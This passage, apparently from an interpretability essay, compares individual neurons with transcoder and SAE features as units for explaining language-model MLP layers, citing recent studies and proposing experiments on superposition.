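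Cammarata thinks that most neurons that still look confusing gained their triggers by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might think its triggers were unrelated. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90 per cent of cases had one main job and another 7 per cent had two related jobs. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff below which activations are ignored, and Cammarata calls the account a working hypothesis.

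Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with a more systematic study at Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many separate groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron's behaviour. Another model, given only the description, could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. Substituting its predictions of the neuron's activation on each token repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

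The 95 per cent figure comes from telling activating passages apart from random text, which is easier than telling them apart from passages on a similar subject. The predictions of strength also cover only high activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons respond to unrelated things. Still, these results are very different from those for the one-layer model of 2023, in which Bricken and colleagues' rater could not suggest a meaning for the median neuron.

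### Transcoder features that are really neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that transcoders often learn individual neurons, which we would not expect if neurons were too mixed up to interpret. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both closely matched those of one neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3 27B, they accounted for 83 per cent of activations.

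Neuron features were also the most reproducible. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features, 94 per cent of neuron features had a match in a second training run, compared with 30 per cent of all features. Neuron features responded to changes in the layer's input much as the real neurons did, while the remaining features matched the layer's behaviour less well.

The paper says that only neuron features recur between runs, but in its largest dictionaries, which have about a million features, only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring features were neuron features. More than twice as many features recurred in these dictionaries as in the smallest ones, although the share that recurred fell from 30 to about 2 per cent. This pattern is what the atomic theory would predict, and it suggests that large transcoders find some consistent directions that aren't single neurons.

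Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons with transcoders as replacements for an MLP layer. They kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained one matrix to correct the result. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with a transcoder, even though the neurons reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves its reconstruction score without affecting the model's predictions.

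Learned dictionaries still have several advantages over neurons. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they are highly active, but much harder when they are weakly active. Neuron features are also much rarer in early layers. The difference was clearest in a test on 1,500 specific two-word phrases, where the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 76 per cent of cases and the best neuron almost never was. Yet probes on the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, another example of probes scoring highly without a feature for the concept. Models with more neurons may need dictionaries less, since neurons in one mixture-of-experts model matched the phrase in 20 per cent of cases.

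Neurons also can't replace directions in the residual stream. A large model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions would have to overlap even if every neuron had a single meaning. Such neurons would be evidence against superposition inside MLP layers, but they wouldn't rule it out in the stream that connects those layers.

### What evidence would decide

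The recurring transcoder features that match no neuron would make a good test of superposition in MLP layers. If the model stores a phrase across many neurons, later layers should use that combination, and erasing it should harm the model's predictions about the phrase more than erasing the most active neurons or a random direction of the same size. If later layers never use such combinations, Cammarata's explanation becomes much more likely.

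Researchers also need to know what the weak neuron activations do. The 2.9 per cent rise in prediction error is an average, so it could come from a few kinds of text on which the model does much worse. Testing the model separately on rare facts and unusual behaviours would show whether it is safe to ignore the weak activations. If it isn't, the case for dictionaries would be stronger than the case for neurons at low strengths, because dictionary features are easier to interpret there.

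The most useful next experiment on SAEs would repeat the atomic-features tests on the residual stream, using several seeds at each dictionary size. It would also train SAEs with the same settings on a randomised copy of the model. A feature that recurs across seeds, sizes and datasets but is absent from the randomised copy would be hard to dismiss as a product of the method. Showing that the model uses the feature would still require an intervention.
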